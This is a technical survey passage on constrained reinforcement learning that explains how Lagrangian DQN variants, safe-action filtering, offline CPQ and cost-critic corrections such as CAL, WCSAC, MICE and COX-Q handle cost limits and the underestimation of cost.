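Updating the value of one state-action pair in a Q-table leaves the others unchanged, but a deep Q-network computes all its values from shared weights, so each update changes many values. This makes it harder to keep the values accurate as λ changes. Each change in λ alters the correct value of every action that might lead to a cost, and the network has to relearn all these values together. *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that standard DQN has no mechanism for enforcing a safety constraint, so the designer has to add one.

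### What a change in λ does to the Q-values

SafeDQN, the baseline that Girstl and colleagues trained on r − λc, is about the simplest constrained DQN possible. After each episode, it moves λ by 0.001 for every unit of cost above or below the budget. The replay buffer stores r and c separately, so each batch can use the current λ. Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022), in *How to Learn from Risk*, explain that stored values of r − λc would quickly go stale, but that even separate storage leaves considerable errors in the Q-network whenever λ changes. The learning target shows where these errors come from:

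r − λc + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The first part uses the new λ, but Q(s′, a′) comes from a network trained at older values. In SafeDQN, the copy of the network that supplies Q(s′, a′) refreshes every 500 steps, so a correction moves back along a route roughly one step per refresh. It takes about 10,000 steps to reach a state 20 steps before a hazard. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so λ will have changed at least ten times by then. Shared weights can spread the correction faster, though not always accurately.

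Small changes in λ can also have large effects on behaviour. Suppose the robot can drive through a hazard, with an expected reward of 0.80 and a cost of 6, or around it, with a reward of 0.70 and no cost.

| λ | Through: 0.80 − 6λ | Around | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 0.704 | 0.700 | Through |
| 0.017 | 0.698 | 0.700 | Around |

With a budget of 5, one episode with a cost of 6 raises λ by 0.001, which is enough to change the action. The next episode has no cost, so λ drops by 0.005 and the robot drives through the hazard again. As in the two-action problem, this cycle would continue even with exact Q-values, and the robot would drive through the hazard in five episodes out of six.

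The greedy action changes when λ equals the reward gained per unit of cost, here 0.10/6. In a state nearer the edge of the hazard, the shortcut might gain 0.05 in reward at a cost of 3. The ratio is the same, so the greedy action changes at the same λ. If hazards are spread evenly over a room, many states will have similar ratios, and their greedy actions will change at nearly the same λ.

The change from 0.704 to 0.698 is also small compared with the errors a neural network normally makes. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often such errors change the greedy action in Atari games without a cost limit. In a common variant of DQN, a single update changed it in about 9% of states. They had also asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and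 the median answer was 1,000.

A moving λ can't be the main cause of this, because Schaul and colleagues' experiments had no λ. The rate stayed similar when they fixed the training data and the learning targets, but fell sharply when they replaced deep learning with a linear model. It also fell with a method that widens the gap between the best and second-best actions. A cost limit probably narrows that gap, since it tends to push λ towards values at which two actions tie.

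One response is to change λ less often. Schmidt and colleagues update it every 2,000 steps, which they found stable and efficient. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) instead modifies the critic in SAC-Lagrangian to predict the distribution of future rewards rather than only their average, because changes in λ may destabilise direct estimates. The problem gets worse if every state has its own λ, computed by a second network. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues report that the usual λ update then causes severe oscillations, and they instead train the second network by regression towards a target value.

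### Separate networks for reward and cost

Schmidt's group took λ out of the learning targets altogether. Their algorithm, which they also named SafeDQN, has one network for reward and another for cost, with these targets:

Q(s, a):  r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Q_C(s, a):  c + γ minₐ′ Q_C(s′, a′)

The agent uses λ only when it acts, choosing the action with the highest Q − λQ_C, so neither network goes out of date when λ changes.

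However, neither network evaluates the policy the agent follows. Q estimates the reward the agent would collect if it ignored cost from the next step onwards, and Q_C estimates the cost it would incur if it minimised cost without regard to reward.

Suppose a car can turn right onto a road with a reward of 6 and a cost of 1, or left towards a junction. At the junction, the fast lane has a reward of 10 and a cost of 8, and the slow lane has a reward of 2 and no cost. Without discounting, the reward network values a left turn at 10, because of the fast lane, and the cost network values it at 0, because of the slow lane, though no route offers both. The agent therefore scores left at 10 and right at 6 − λ, so it turns left at every λ. With a cost limit of 1, turning right is the best policy, but the agent never finds it. A single network trained on r − λc would find it at λ = 1.5, for example,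 where left is worth 2 and right is worth 4.5.

Schmidt and colleagues also tested a version that avoids this error by using the combined score to choose a′ in both targets, much as Triple-Q does. Both networks then evaluate the policy the agent follows. The targets depend on λ again, but only through a′, so a change in λ directly affects them only if it changes the greedy action.

They compared the two versions in six simulated driving scenarios, with four training runs each. The version with separate targets had no crashes in five scenarios and an 18% crash rate in the sixth, highway driving. The alternative had no crashes in four scenarios, a 1% crash rate in another and a 38% rate in highway driving. Its return was higher at the roundabout (97 against 44) and lower where a highway split (88 against 132), but returns varied widely between runs. It also oscillated less noticeably. These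 crash rates come from policies selected from the safer part of each run, so they are lower than the rates over all of training.

The experiment is a weak test of the flaw in the separate targets. A crash also reduced the reward by 100, so the reward network learned to avoid crashes without the cost network. When the researchers checked the cost network separately, it gave high risk estimates to between 81% and 96% of the actions that immediately led to a crash. That check covers only the next step, and the two networks' assumptions differ in the steps after it.

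### SafeDSR: one model of future visits

Girstl and colleagues object that separate networks for reward and cost waste computation because both have to learn how the environment works. Their SafeDSR learns this once, using a successor representation. In its simplest form, a successor representation is a table of how often the agent can expect to visit each state after taking a given action, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its reward and summing over all states gives Q, and doing the same with cost gives K. If an action leads to three expected discounted visits to hazard states, each with a cost of 1, K is 3.

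A robot with a continuous position has too many states for such a table. SafeDSR therefore describes each state-action pair by 128 numbers, called features and written φ(s, a), and estimates reward and cost as weighted sums of them. A network M predicts the discounted total of future features:

target for M(s, a):  φ(s, a) + γ M(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) = w_r · M(s, a)  and  K(s, a) = w_c · M(s, a)

Here w_r and w_c are the weights for reward and cost. Girstl's group say that λ affects only decisions, not the learned predictions, but their pseudocode chooses a′ by the highest Q − λK, so λ also affects what M learns. This is useful because M then describes the policy the agent follows, apart from its random moves, but M goes out of date when a new value of λ changes the greedy action.

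The design also makes it easier to adapt when hazards move, because the agent can relearn w_r and w_c without retraining M. In one test, the researchers trained an agent around a diamond-shaped pattern of cost cells and then switched to a square one. The agent adapted quickly after updating only these weights. However, M still predicted the old policy's visits, so the agent estimated the cost of the new hazards as if it would keep following that policy. When the researchers swapped the diamond's safe and hazardous areas, retraining the whole model sometimes made agents worse if their features had not been pretrained on random observations.

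### The experiment with one to three rooms

The main experiment compared SafeDSR with SafeDQN and eleven algorithms from OmniSafe in mazes of one, two and three rooms. The agent's steps varied slightly in length. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, lost 0.01 per step and incurred a cost of 1 for each step in a cost cell. Each algorithm trained for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds and a cost budget of 5.

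Girstl's group counted "safe goals", meaning episodes in which the agent reached the goal at a cost of at most 5. This criterion is stricter than a limit on average cost. The robot that drives through the hazard in five episodes out of six has an average cost of exactly 5, but only one of its six episodes would count as a safe goal.

In one room, PPO and TRPO with PID control achieved safe goals in more than 80% of episodes by the end of training, compared with about 70% for SafeDQN and SafeDSR. Only SafeDSR exceeded 60% in two rooms and 30% in three. The table gives the number of safe goals over all of training and the average episode cost at the end, both averaged over the middle half of the seeds.

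| Algorithm | Safe goals: 1 room | 2 rooms | 3 rooms | Final cost: 1 room | 2 rooms | 3 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID | 5,767 | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| TRPO with PID | 6,899 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,012 | 4 | 0 | 18.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| SafeDQN | 8,164 | 98 | 0 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| SafeDSR | 3,792 | 2,138 | 682 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 5.8 |

The PID methods kept their cost low in the larger mazes by never reaching the goal. Their final reward was −10, the score for using up all 1,000 steps. PPO-Lagrangian often reached the goal but went straight through the cost cells. All the algorithms reached the goal thousands of times in three rooms without cost cells, so the mazes were not too hard.

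This result is only weak evidence that Q-learning handles constraints better. The researchers tuned SafeDSR for the study but ran the OmniSafe algorithms on default settings, which they acknowledge may have made these baselines underperform. They also suspect that the baselines explored too little. SafeDSR and SafeDQN made a random move 25% of the time even late in training, and ignored cost for the first 100,000 steps because λ stayed at zero. Training the OmniSafe algorithms for five times as long made little difference.

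SafeDQN explored in the same way as SafeDSR, so exploration can't explain the gap between them. Girstl and colleagues attribute it mainly to SafeDSR's shared model of future visits. But they also ran ten updates per training step for SafeDSR and only one for SafeDQN, with batches twice as large, so SafeDSR learned from roughly twenty times as many sampled transitions. This may account for part of its lead. SafeDQN did much better in two rooms when it trained for longer.

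SafeDSR was not reliably safe in three rooms either. Its final cost of 5.8 was slightly over the budget, and the average over all ten seeds was 26.

### Restricting the choice to safe actions

Other designs do without λ. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, let the agent choose only among actions judged safe, and apply the same restriction inside the learning target:

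r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over the safe actions a′ in s′

A small example shows why the target needs the restriction. At a fork, the upper path leads to an unsafe route worth 3 and a safe one worth 1, while the lower path leads to a safe route worth 2. Ordinary Q-learning values the upper path at 3. If the agent filters out unsafe actions only when it acts, it takes the upper path, where the only safe route is worth 1. With the restriction in the target, the upper path is valued at 1, so the agent takes the lower path. Schmidt's separate networks have the same kind of error, because their Q-values are based on a future policy that the agent won't follow.

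Some rules need a prediction to decide which actions are safe. For a limit of two lane changes in ten seconds, the agent predicts how many it will make over its next five decisions. It estimates the number for one decision, then adds the next state's one-decision estimate to get the number for two, and so on up to five. This limit starts again at every moment, unlike a budget for a whole episode. A limit of 25 hazard steps in 1,000 would need up to 1,000 of these estimates, and the agent would also have to track how much of the budget it had used.

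Kalweit's group tested the method on simulated lane changes, using a fixed set of 500,000 transitions. It was the only method to satisfy all the constraints at every step, and it also kept close to the desired speed. They tried 50 settings for each of two penalty-based alternatives, which produced either fast driving with many violations or slow driving with few. DQN with a filter only at decision time never changed lanes. However, a hand-built traffic model determined which lane changes were safe from collision, so the network did not have to learn this.

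They also trained on about 20,000 transitions from recordings of human drivers on German highways. The resulting policy matched the one trained in simulation with 20 to 40 vehicles on the road, but did worse with 50 or more.

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) restricts action probabilities instead of individual actions, which lets the agent randomise. The method starts from a policy that meets the cost limit and divides the unused part of the limit among the steps of an episode. If the policy's expected cost is 2, the limit is 5 and an episode lasts 60 steps on average, each step gets 3/60 = 0.05. In every state, the new policy may raise the predicted future cost by at most 0.05. The agent solves a small linear program to find the best probabilities within this allowance.

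In the two-action problem, always playing B is safe and leaves the whole budget of 0.4 for a single step. A costs 1 more than B, so the agent may play A with probability 0.4, which is optimal. In general, the exact method keeps every new policy within the limit, but it finds the optimal policy only if the starting policy is close enough to the optimal one.

The deep version, safe DQN, replaces the exact values with networks that estimate reward, cost and remaining episode length. It also trains a policy network to imitate the linear program's solutions, so it is no longer strictly value-based. Chow and colleagues tested it on a 25 × 25 grid with obstacles. Once it found a safe policy, its later policies stayed safe, while Lagrangian methods often earned less reward and were more likely to exceed the cost limit. The theory requires a starting policy that meets the limit, but these runs started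 from a random policy, which may not meet it, so the theory alone does not explain the result.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Learning from a fixed dataset requires an off-policy method, but the agent can't test its predictions during training. If a Q-network overvalues an action that never appears in the data, an agent that is still exploring will try the action and discover the mistake. An offline agent can't try it, so the error remains and affects the policy it learns.

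A common remedy is to keep the learned policy close to the one that collected the data. This conflicts with a cost limit when some of the data is unsafe, because a policy that imitates the data closely will also be unsafe. Discarding the unsafe data loses useful high-reward transitions. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat unfamiliar actions as if they were unsafe. Their algorithm, CPQ, has three parts:

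1. A separate network learns which actions are typical of the data, and CPQ raises the predicted cost of the others above the limit.
2. The target for the reward critic is r + γQ(s′, a′) if the predicted cost of a′ is within the limit, and r alone if it is not.
3. An actor learns to choose actions with high predicted reward, and actions over the limit again count as zero.

Counting an unsafe future as zero is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, as CPQ assumes. In Girstl's maze, where the agent loses 0.01 per step, an unsafe action could look better than a long safe route. CPQ also compares the cost from the current state onwards with the full limit, without subtracting the cost the agent has already incurred.

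Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated walking and running robots with a limit on motor torque. For each robot, half of the two million transitions came from a safe policy trained with CPO and half from an unsafe one trained with PPO. CPQ achieved higher reward than the other offline methods while staying within the limit. One competing method used separate multipliers for the cost limit and for closeness to the data, and the two rose in turn until they outweighed the reward. Another, based on Q-learning without protection against unfamiliar actions, diverged on all three robots. CPQ was sometimes more cautious than necessary because it misclassified familiar actions as unfamiliar.

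A designer can also change the cost limit and retrain CPQ on the same data.

### Why continuous actions lead to an actor

All the value-based designs above compare actions from a list. SafeDQN takes the maximum over the list, Kalweit's method checks each action for safety, and Chow's linear program has one probability per action. With continuous actions, each of these steps becomes a search. A cost limit makes the search harder because the safe actions may form separate regions, such as steering left or right of an obstacle but not straight at it.

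Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by limiting the agent to high-level decisions. Kalweit's agent chose between keeping its lane, moving left and moving right, while a conventional controller handled acceleration. Schmidt's agent chose lanes and target speeds from a short list. This approach suits highway driving better than a legged robot like Doggo.

Girstl and colleagues suggest using actor-critic methods such as DDPG, TD3 and SAC to extend SafeDSR to continuous actions, but they have not yet tried this. CPQ already uses an actor.

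An actor also gives the separate reward and cost critics the same policy to evaluate. When λ changes, both critics remain valid for that policy, so only the actor needs to be updated in response. Once the actor changes, the critics have to learn the new policy's value from data collected mostly by older policies.

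## Why off-policy cost estimates come out too low, and how methods correct them

The actor searches for actions with a low predicted cost. Some of the actions it finds are safe, and others only look safe because the cost critic underestimates their cost. The actions it chooses are therefore more likely than average to have an underestimated cost. The critic's errors would do limited harm if they were too high as often as too low for these actions.

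### From small errors to a large bias

Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is off by +2 or −2, independently and with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average. But if the agent takes the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is 12 only when both errors are +2, which happens one time in four. Otherwise it is 8, so the average is 9. With four such actions, the average drops to 8.25, because there are more chances for an error of −2.

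The critic then learns from these low estimates. Its target is c + γ Q_C(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent would choose next, so an error of −1 in the next state lowers the estimate for the current one by γ. If the same error recurs at every step, the total bias b satisfies b = γ(b − 1), which gives

b = −γ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the bias reaches −9. A policy with a true cost of 10 then has an estimated cost of 1, so it appears to satisfy a limit of 5. Real errors don't recur this regularly, and new data corrects some of them, but γ is usually closer to 1, so they can build up over more steps.

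An actor-critic such as SAC takes no explicit minimum over actions. As Wu and colleagues explain, the bias still arises whenever λ is above zero, because training then pushes the actor towards actions with a lower predicted cost. Raising λ strengthens this push and can make the cost estimate less accurate. Suppose one of the two actions earns 3 more reward, while both still have a true cost of 10. The two cost estimates can differ by at most 4. At λ = 0.5, the weighted difference is at most 2, so the agent always takes the more rewarding action, and its estimated cost is right on average. At λ = 1, the difference can outweigh the extra reward, and the average estimate falls to 9.

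Overestimates of cost spread less easily than underestimates because the actor avoids actions with a high predicted cost, so those predictions rarely enter a learning target. But the agent then seldom collects the data that would show such an action is safe.

### A small error against a fixed limit

If every cost estimate is too low by 9, the agent still ranks its actions correctly, but λ moves in the wrong direction. In the example, the true cost exceeds the limit by 5, so with a step size of 0.01, λ should rise by 0.05. But the estimate of 1 is below the limit by 4, so λ falls by 0.04. It keeps falling until it reaches zero, and then the agent is no longer penalized for incurring cost.

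Discounting leaves little room for error. To compare a discounted critic with an episode limit, Li and colleagues convert the limit with a formula that assumes costs are spread evenly over an episode of T steps:

d = d_episode (1 − γᵀ) / ( T (1 − γ) )

Their navigation tasks allow the robot to spend 10 steps in danger per 400-step episode. With γ = 0.975, this converts to a discounted cost limit of almost exactly 1. A seemingly small underestimate of 0.5 therefore lets the robot spend 15 steps per episode in danger instead of 10.

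### What old data and rare costs add

The errors come from the neural network, which on-policy methods also use. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* compared the cost predictions of two on-policy methods, CPO and PID-Lagrangian, with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy, and found the predictions consistently too low in several environments. Fresh data therefore does not prevent the bias. The bias can make a dangerous action look better than a safe one, even in methods that compare measured costs with the limit.

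Replayed data makes the errors larger. The target uses the network's prediction for the action the current actor would take in s′, and the buffer may contain few or no examples of that action. The network then has to extrapolate, and the data can't correct its prediction until the agent tries the action and the new transitions make up a reasonable share of the batches.

A network that learns from its own predictions can also become unstable when the data comes from another policy. In a standard two-state example, the critic has a single weight, w, and predicts a cost of w in the first state and 2w in the second. The first state leads to the second, the episode then ends, and neither state has any cost, so the correct weight is 0. An update in the first state moves w towards γ × 2w. With γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, this increases w by 8% each time. An update in the second state moves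 the prediction towards 0 and shrinks w by 40%. A policy that passes through both states generates both updates, so w soon approaches 0. If the data contains only transitions from the first state, w grows without limit.

Replay buffers rarely hold such unbalanced data, and the delayed critic copies used to compute the targets slow this growth. The instability also doesn't favor low estimates by itself, since a positive w grows as fast as a negative one. But it amplifies existing errors, and the actor keeps selecting actions whose costs are underestimated.

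A third problem is that costs are rare. In the navigation tasks, a robot exactly at the cost limit incurs a cost on 2.5% of its steps, so a batch of 256 transitions contains about six with a cost. The rest have a cost of 0, and a critic can fit them well by predicting almost no cost.

### Why the lower of two critics is the wrong choice

In ordinary RL the same selection effect makes reward estimates too high, because the actor prefers actions whose value the critic overestimates. TD3 and SAC counter this with two critics that start from different weights, and use the lower of their two predictions in the learning target. For cost, the lower prediction adds to the bias. The effect is easy to calculate in the two-action example if each critic makes its own independent errors of ±2:

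| Cost estimate used | Average for one given action | Average for the action that looks cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 10 | 9 |
| Lower of two critics | 9 | 8.25 |
| Higher of two critics | 11 | 10.25 |

Taking the higher of the two critics' predictions nearly cancels the bias in this example, but only because of the particular numbers used. With more actions, the estimate would be too low again, and if both critics made the same errors, adding the second would not change the estimate.

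A designer who trains one critic on the reward minus a penalty can't choose a suitable direction for the estimation bias. Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023), in *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested SAC and TD3 this way on Safety Gym. Both underestimated the combined value in every task with the two simpler robots. An error in the combined value rarely affects reward and cost equally, so the agents overemphasised one of them, usually cost, and often failed to learn the task.

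### What happened to SAC-Lagrangian

Wu and colleagues measured the bias in SAC-Lagrangian, the standard off-policy baseline, on two tasks. In PointButton2, a simple robot has to press the right button among fixed and moving hazards. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. Throughout training, they compared the cost critic's estimates with the discounted cost measured in test episodes. The estimates were far too low, and the policies repeatedly exceeded their cost limits.

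The two problems occurring together doesn't prove that one caused the other, but a later experiment provides better evidence. When the researchers removed only the correction for underestimation from their own algorithm, CAL, violations became much more frequent. On PointButton2 and on CarButton1, a similar task with a harder-to-steer car, the policy still exceeded the limit at the end of training.

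### CAL: an upper bound from several critics

CAL, short for Conservative Augmented Lagrangian, trains E cost critics on the same data. They differ only in their initial weights, so they tend to agree where data is plentiful and disagree where it is scarce. CAL replaces the single estimate with an upper confidence bound:

Q_UCB(s, a) = mean(Q₁, …, Q_E) + k · std(Q₁, …, Q_E)

Suppose five critics predict costs of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. Their mean is 1.0 and their standard deviation is 0.28. The bound is 1.14 with k = 0.5 and 1.57 with k = 2, so under a limit of 1.2 the action looks acceptable only with the smaller k. The correction depends on disagreement between the critics, so if all five have seen almost no costs and predict values near zero, the bound is also near zero. Wu and colleagues found something similar on PointButton2, where the bound did not exceed the true cost early in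 training, which they attribute to the scarcity of costs there.

An upper bound also excludes policies that are in fact safe. To win some of these back, CAL adds a squared penalty to the Lagrangian, a technique known as the augmented Lagrangian method. The actor maximises the average of

Q_R − λ (Q_UCB − d) − (ρ/2) (Q_UCB − d)²

where Q_R is the predicted reward and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The actor then behaves as if the price of cost were

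max(0, λ + ρ (Q_UCB − d))

With λ = 0.5, ρ = 10 and d = 1, an estimated cost of 1.1 triples the penalty weight to 1.5, while an estimate of 0.95 reduces it to zero. This works like the proportional term in the PID rule, but uses the estimated cost instead of the measured one. The penalty weight drops as soon as the policy returns within the limit, which prevents the long periods of excessive caution that a slowly falling λ causes.

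The two parts of CAL reinforce each other. As the policy settles near the limit, the agent collects more data there, the critics' estimates get closer together, and the safety margin shrinks without any change to k. In the two tasks above, the gap between the bound and the true cost narrowed during training. CAL with k = 0.5 also violated the limit less often than an agent that used only the upper bound with k = 2.

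On nine tasks from Safety Gym and a set of speed-limited robots, CAL achieved more reward within the cost limit than three other off-policy methods, after only 100,000 to 500,000 steps. It matched the best on-policy methods with far less data. In the ablations, a larger k generally lowered cost but eventually limited reward, and a very large ρ slowed learning because it penalized the policy so heavily for crossing the conservative limit. Without the squared term, the policy oscillated badly.

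The right degree of caution also depends on how the designer defines cost. According to Li and colleagues, CAL's original speed tests ran 20 updates per environment step and used the robot's current speed as the cost, which gives the critic a signal at every step. When they instead set the cost to 1 for speeding and 0 otherwise, 20 updates per step quickly made the policy too cautious to earn much reward, so they reduced the number to one.

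### WCSAC: limiting the worst outcomes

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, had a different aim. They wanted to limit the cost of bad episodes, which an average can hide. Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, therefore limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst fraction α of outcomes. One network predicts the mean of the future cost, Q_C, and another its variance, V_C. If the cost has a normal distribution, the CVaR is

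Q_C + [ φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α ] √V_C

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor in brackets is about 0.8 for α = 0.5 and 1.75 for α = 0.1. Both the actor and the λ update use this figure in place of the expected cost, so any underestimate of the mean has to exceed the added margin before it makes an unsafe policy look safe.

CAL's margin reflects uncertainty in the critics' cost estimates and shrinks as they improve, whereas WCSAC's margin reflects how much the cost itself varies, so collecting more data doesn't remove it. WCSAC's margin can take up most of the cost budget. If a robot's episode cost has a standard deviation of 20, then under a limit of 25 and α = 0.5 its average cost may be at most 9. With α = 0.1, no average would be low enough, and the robot would have to make its cost less variable, probably by staying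 well away from hazards and giving up reward.

The normal distribution also describes rare, severe costs poorly. Suppose an episode costs 100 with 5% probability and nothing otherwise. The average of the worst 5% of outcomes is 100, but the normal formula gives about 50. In a follow-up paper, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that the normal approximation can underestimate cost. They add a version that learns the quantiles of the cost distribution, which are the values below which given fractions of outcomes fall. This version behaved more cautiously and controlled risk better in complex environments.

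Both versions can still underestimate costs because they calculate their margin from learned predictions. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that WCSAC also sets λ from the critic's estimate of risk, so if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too small. Setting λ by hand doesn't fully solve this. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) tests the normal version with α = 0.1 and λ fixed at 5 on four simulated walking and running robots. For two of the robots, the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes stayed within the limit of 25 in all three training runs, but for the other two it exceeded the limit in at least one run.

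### MICE: extra cost near remembered dangers

CAL and WCSAC add a margin wherever their predictions vary. MICE, the method introduced in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, raises the cost estimate only near places where the agent has already been in danger. The name stands for Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation. The agent stores the unsafe states from its latest batch of data, compressed by a random projection that roughly preserves the distances between them. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and calculates an extra cost:

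c_I = √( Σ ξ / (l² + ξ) )

Here l is the distance to a stored state and ξ is 0.001. A state identical to all ten gets an extra cost of √10, or about 3.2, before normalisation. At a distance of 0.1 from each, it gets 0.95, and at a distance of 1, only 0.1. The cost critic then learns from the target

c + β c_I + γ Q_C(s′, a′)

The weight β rises when the critic's predictions are below the measured cost of recent episodes and falls when they are above it. It also shrinks over time, so that the estimates can converge to the true cost.

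The researchers built MICE on CPO and on PID-Lagrangian, and trained it for ten million steps on four navigation tasks and four tasks with a speed limit. MICE violated the limits much less than the baselines, with similar or better reward in most tasks, and its estimation error approached zero. On the speed tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. PID-Lagrangian got more reward than MICE with one running robot, but it exceeded the limit to do so.

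A further test suggests that where the extra cost is added matters more than its size. Replacing it with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A constant makes every action look worse by about the same amount, so it doesn't help the agent tell a dangerous action from a safe one.

Li and colleagues think the idea could work off-policy, but the original version relies on fresh data for both its memory and β. The memory holds only states that the latest policy visited, and a trust region keeps the next policy close to those states. β depends on measured costs. An off-policy version would need another way to decide which old dangers are still relevant. The agent must also enter unsafe states before it can remember them, although Li and colleagues suggest filling the memory from an existing dataset where such visits are too expensive.

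### Updates that do not maximise Q

All these corrections adjust the critic's output but leave the actor looking for the lowest predictions. Markowitz and colleagues change how the actor learns. In SAC and TD3, the gradient moves each action in whatever direction improves the critic's prediction, including directions where the improvement is only an error. Their algorithm, OPAC2, instead samples an action from the current policy in a stored state and combines its reward and cost advantages, much as PPO-Lagrangian does:

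A(s, a) = Q_R(s, a) − V_R(s) − λ [ Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s) ]

V_R and V_C are the average reward and cost values that the networks predict for the state. An error cancels out if it is the same for every action in a state. The algorithm sets λ from the cost measured during the most recent period of training, so a critic whose estimates are too low everywhere no longer moves λ in the wrong direction.

The researchers tested the constrained version on the hardest Safety Gym levels, with a limit equal to half the cost of an agent that ignored cost. It earned more reward than the constrained versions of SAC and TD3 in every task, and matched leading on-policy methods with about one-fiftieth of the data. All three off-policy methods reached the target cost, which is surprising given SAC-Lagrangian's failures in the experiments with CAL. If SAC and TD3 also used measured costs to set λ here, that may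 explain the difference. Measurement would then have been enough to bring the average cost to the limit, and the inaccurate critics would mainly have reduced the reward.

The gentler update is less efficient when there is no cost to balance. On ten standard control tasks without penalties, OPAC2 earned less reward than SAC and about as much as TD3, probably because its gradient estimates are noisier. Periodically resetting the networks of SAC and TD3 while keeping the replay buffer reduced the critics' errors, but the agents often performed worse than OPAC2. Resets are also questionable in safe RL, because after each one an untrained policy acts in the environment again.

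*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) also uses measured costs to set λ. It modifies SAC to learn the full distributions of reward and cost, and adjusts λ using episodes that the agent runs for this purpose at intervals during training. The method outperformed every baseline on all sixteen *Safety-Gymnasium* navigation tasks tested, but this can't be attributed to the λ update alone, because the method also adds a running total of cost to the state and penalises only the cost above the budget. In one task, some episodes cost more than twice the budget under an ordinary limit on average cost. Penalising the excess instead almost eliminated it, for a fairly small loss of reward.

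### COX-Q: dropping the lowest predictions

The critics in COX-Q predict quantiles, as in the second version of WCSAC, but Li and colleagues use them to correct the bias directly. They adapt truncated quantile critics, in which several critics each predict a set of evenly spaced quantiles and the algorithm pools and sorts all these values. The algorithm drops the highest values for reward, to counter overestimation, and the lowest values for cost, to counter underestimation, then averages the rest into a learning target.

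Suppose one critic predicts cost quantiles of 0, 0, 1 and 3, and another predicts 0, 1, 2 and 5. Averaging all eight values gives a cost estimate of 1.5, and dropping the two lowest raises it to 2. The designer can adjust the correction in small steps by changing how many values to drop.

On four robots with a speed limit, COX-Q learned faster than the on-policy baselines, and its test cost soon fell to nearly zero. A cost that low leaves most of the budget unused, which could mean lost reward, but the truncation does not seem to have reduced reward much on these tasks. Versions with the same critics and different exploration rules also earned more reward than the baselines.

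Truncation suits navigation less well because costs and the large rewards for reaching a goal are both rare, so dropping too many values can stop the agent from learning. For the five navigation tasks, Li and colleagues therefore kept all the quantiles and, as in WCSAC, trained the actor and adjusted λ using an upper estimate of the average cost over the worse half of outcomes. Over ten training runs per task, COX-Q earned at least as much reward as the other off-policy methods, and clearly more on the two tasks where a car presses buttons and on one where a robot pushes an object. Its training and test costs settled below the limit of 10. The error in its cost estimates converged to zero, while the other methods' estimates were too high or unstable. On-policy methods also stayed within the limit but earned much less reward.

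Early in training, even COX-Q underestimated cost and exceeded the limit. To find out whether exploration was responsible, the researchers compared COX-Q's exploration rule, which restricts exploratory actions that would raise cost, with a less restrictive rule and with no special exploration. The choice had a large effect on training cost in the speed tasks but made almost no difference in the navigation tasks. They conclude that when costs are rare, the main bottleneck is underestimated cost rather than how the agent explores.

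The comparison mainly shows that these exploration rules rarely had a chance to differ. They differ only when the action that promises more reward also raises cost, which happened in fewer than 10% of the early steps. Some other way of exploring might still have reduced the violations. The weight on cost in the actor's objective stayed low because the critics' cost estimates were low, rather than because λ began at 0.001 on these tasks. COX-Q also uses CAL's squared penalty with ρ = 10, so an estimated cost of 1.5 against the converted limit of 1 would have raised the weight to about 5 at once.

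This also suggests that the early bias had little to do with the actor favouring actions with low cost estimates, since it hardly does so while the weight on cost is near zero. More likely, the critics had been trained on too few costs to predict them. If so, a larger safety margin would be a crude remedy, because it would make the agent more cautious without helping it locate the hazards. Li and colleagues instead suggest changing the critics' training data, for example with prioritised replay, which samples transitions more often when the critic's predictions for them are badly wrong.

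## What exploration costs while data are being collected

A cost critic can learn about hazards only from data that include them, and collecting those data can cause harm. An on-policy agent collects data with the policy it is learning, so that policy's measured cost includes the harm. An off-policy agent can collect data with a different policy, so the learned policy may pass every safety test even if many collisions occurred during training.

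### Safe in tests, unsafe in training

Suppose the robot's target policy has a cost of 10 per episode, well under the limit of 25, and also spends 100 steps driving right beside hazards without touching them. The behaviour policy explores by sometimes taking random actions, and on each of those 100 steps there is a 5% chance that this pushes the robot into a hazard. If the robot needs four steps to get out, exploration adds 100 × 0.05 × 4 = 20 hazard steps per episode. This raises the cost from 10 in testing to 30 in training, which is above the limit. Over a million training steps, or 1,000 episodes, exploration adds 20,000 hazard steps that would not show up in tests of the final policy.

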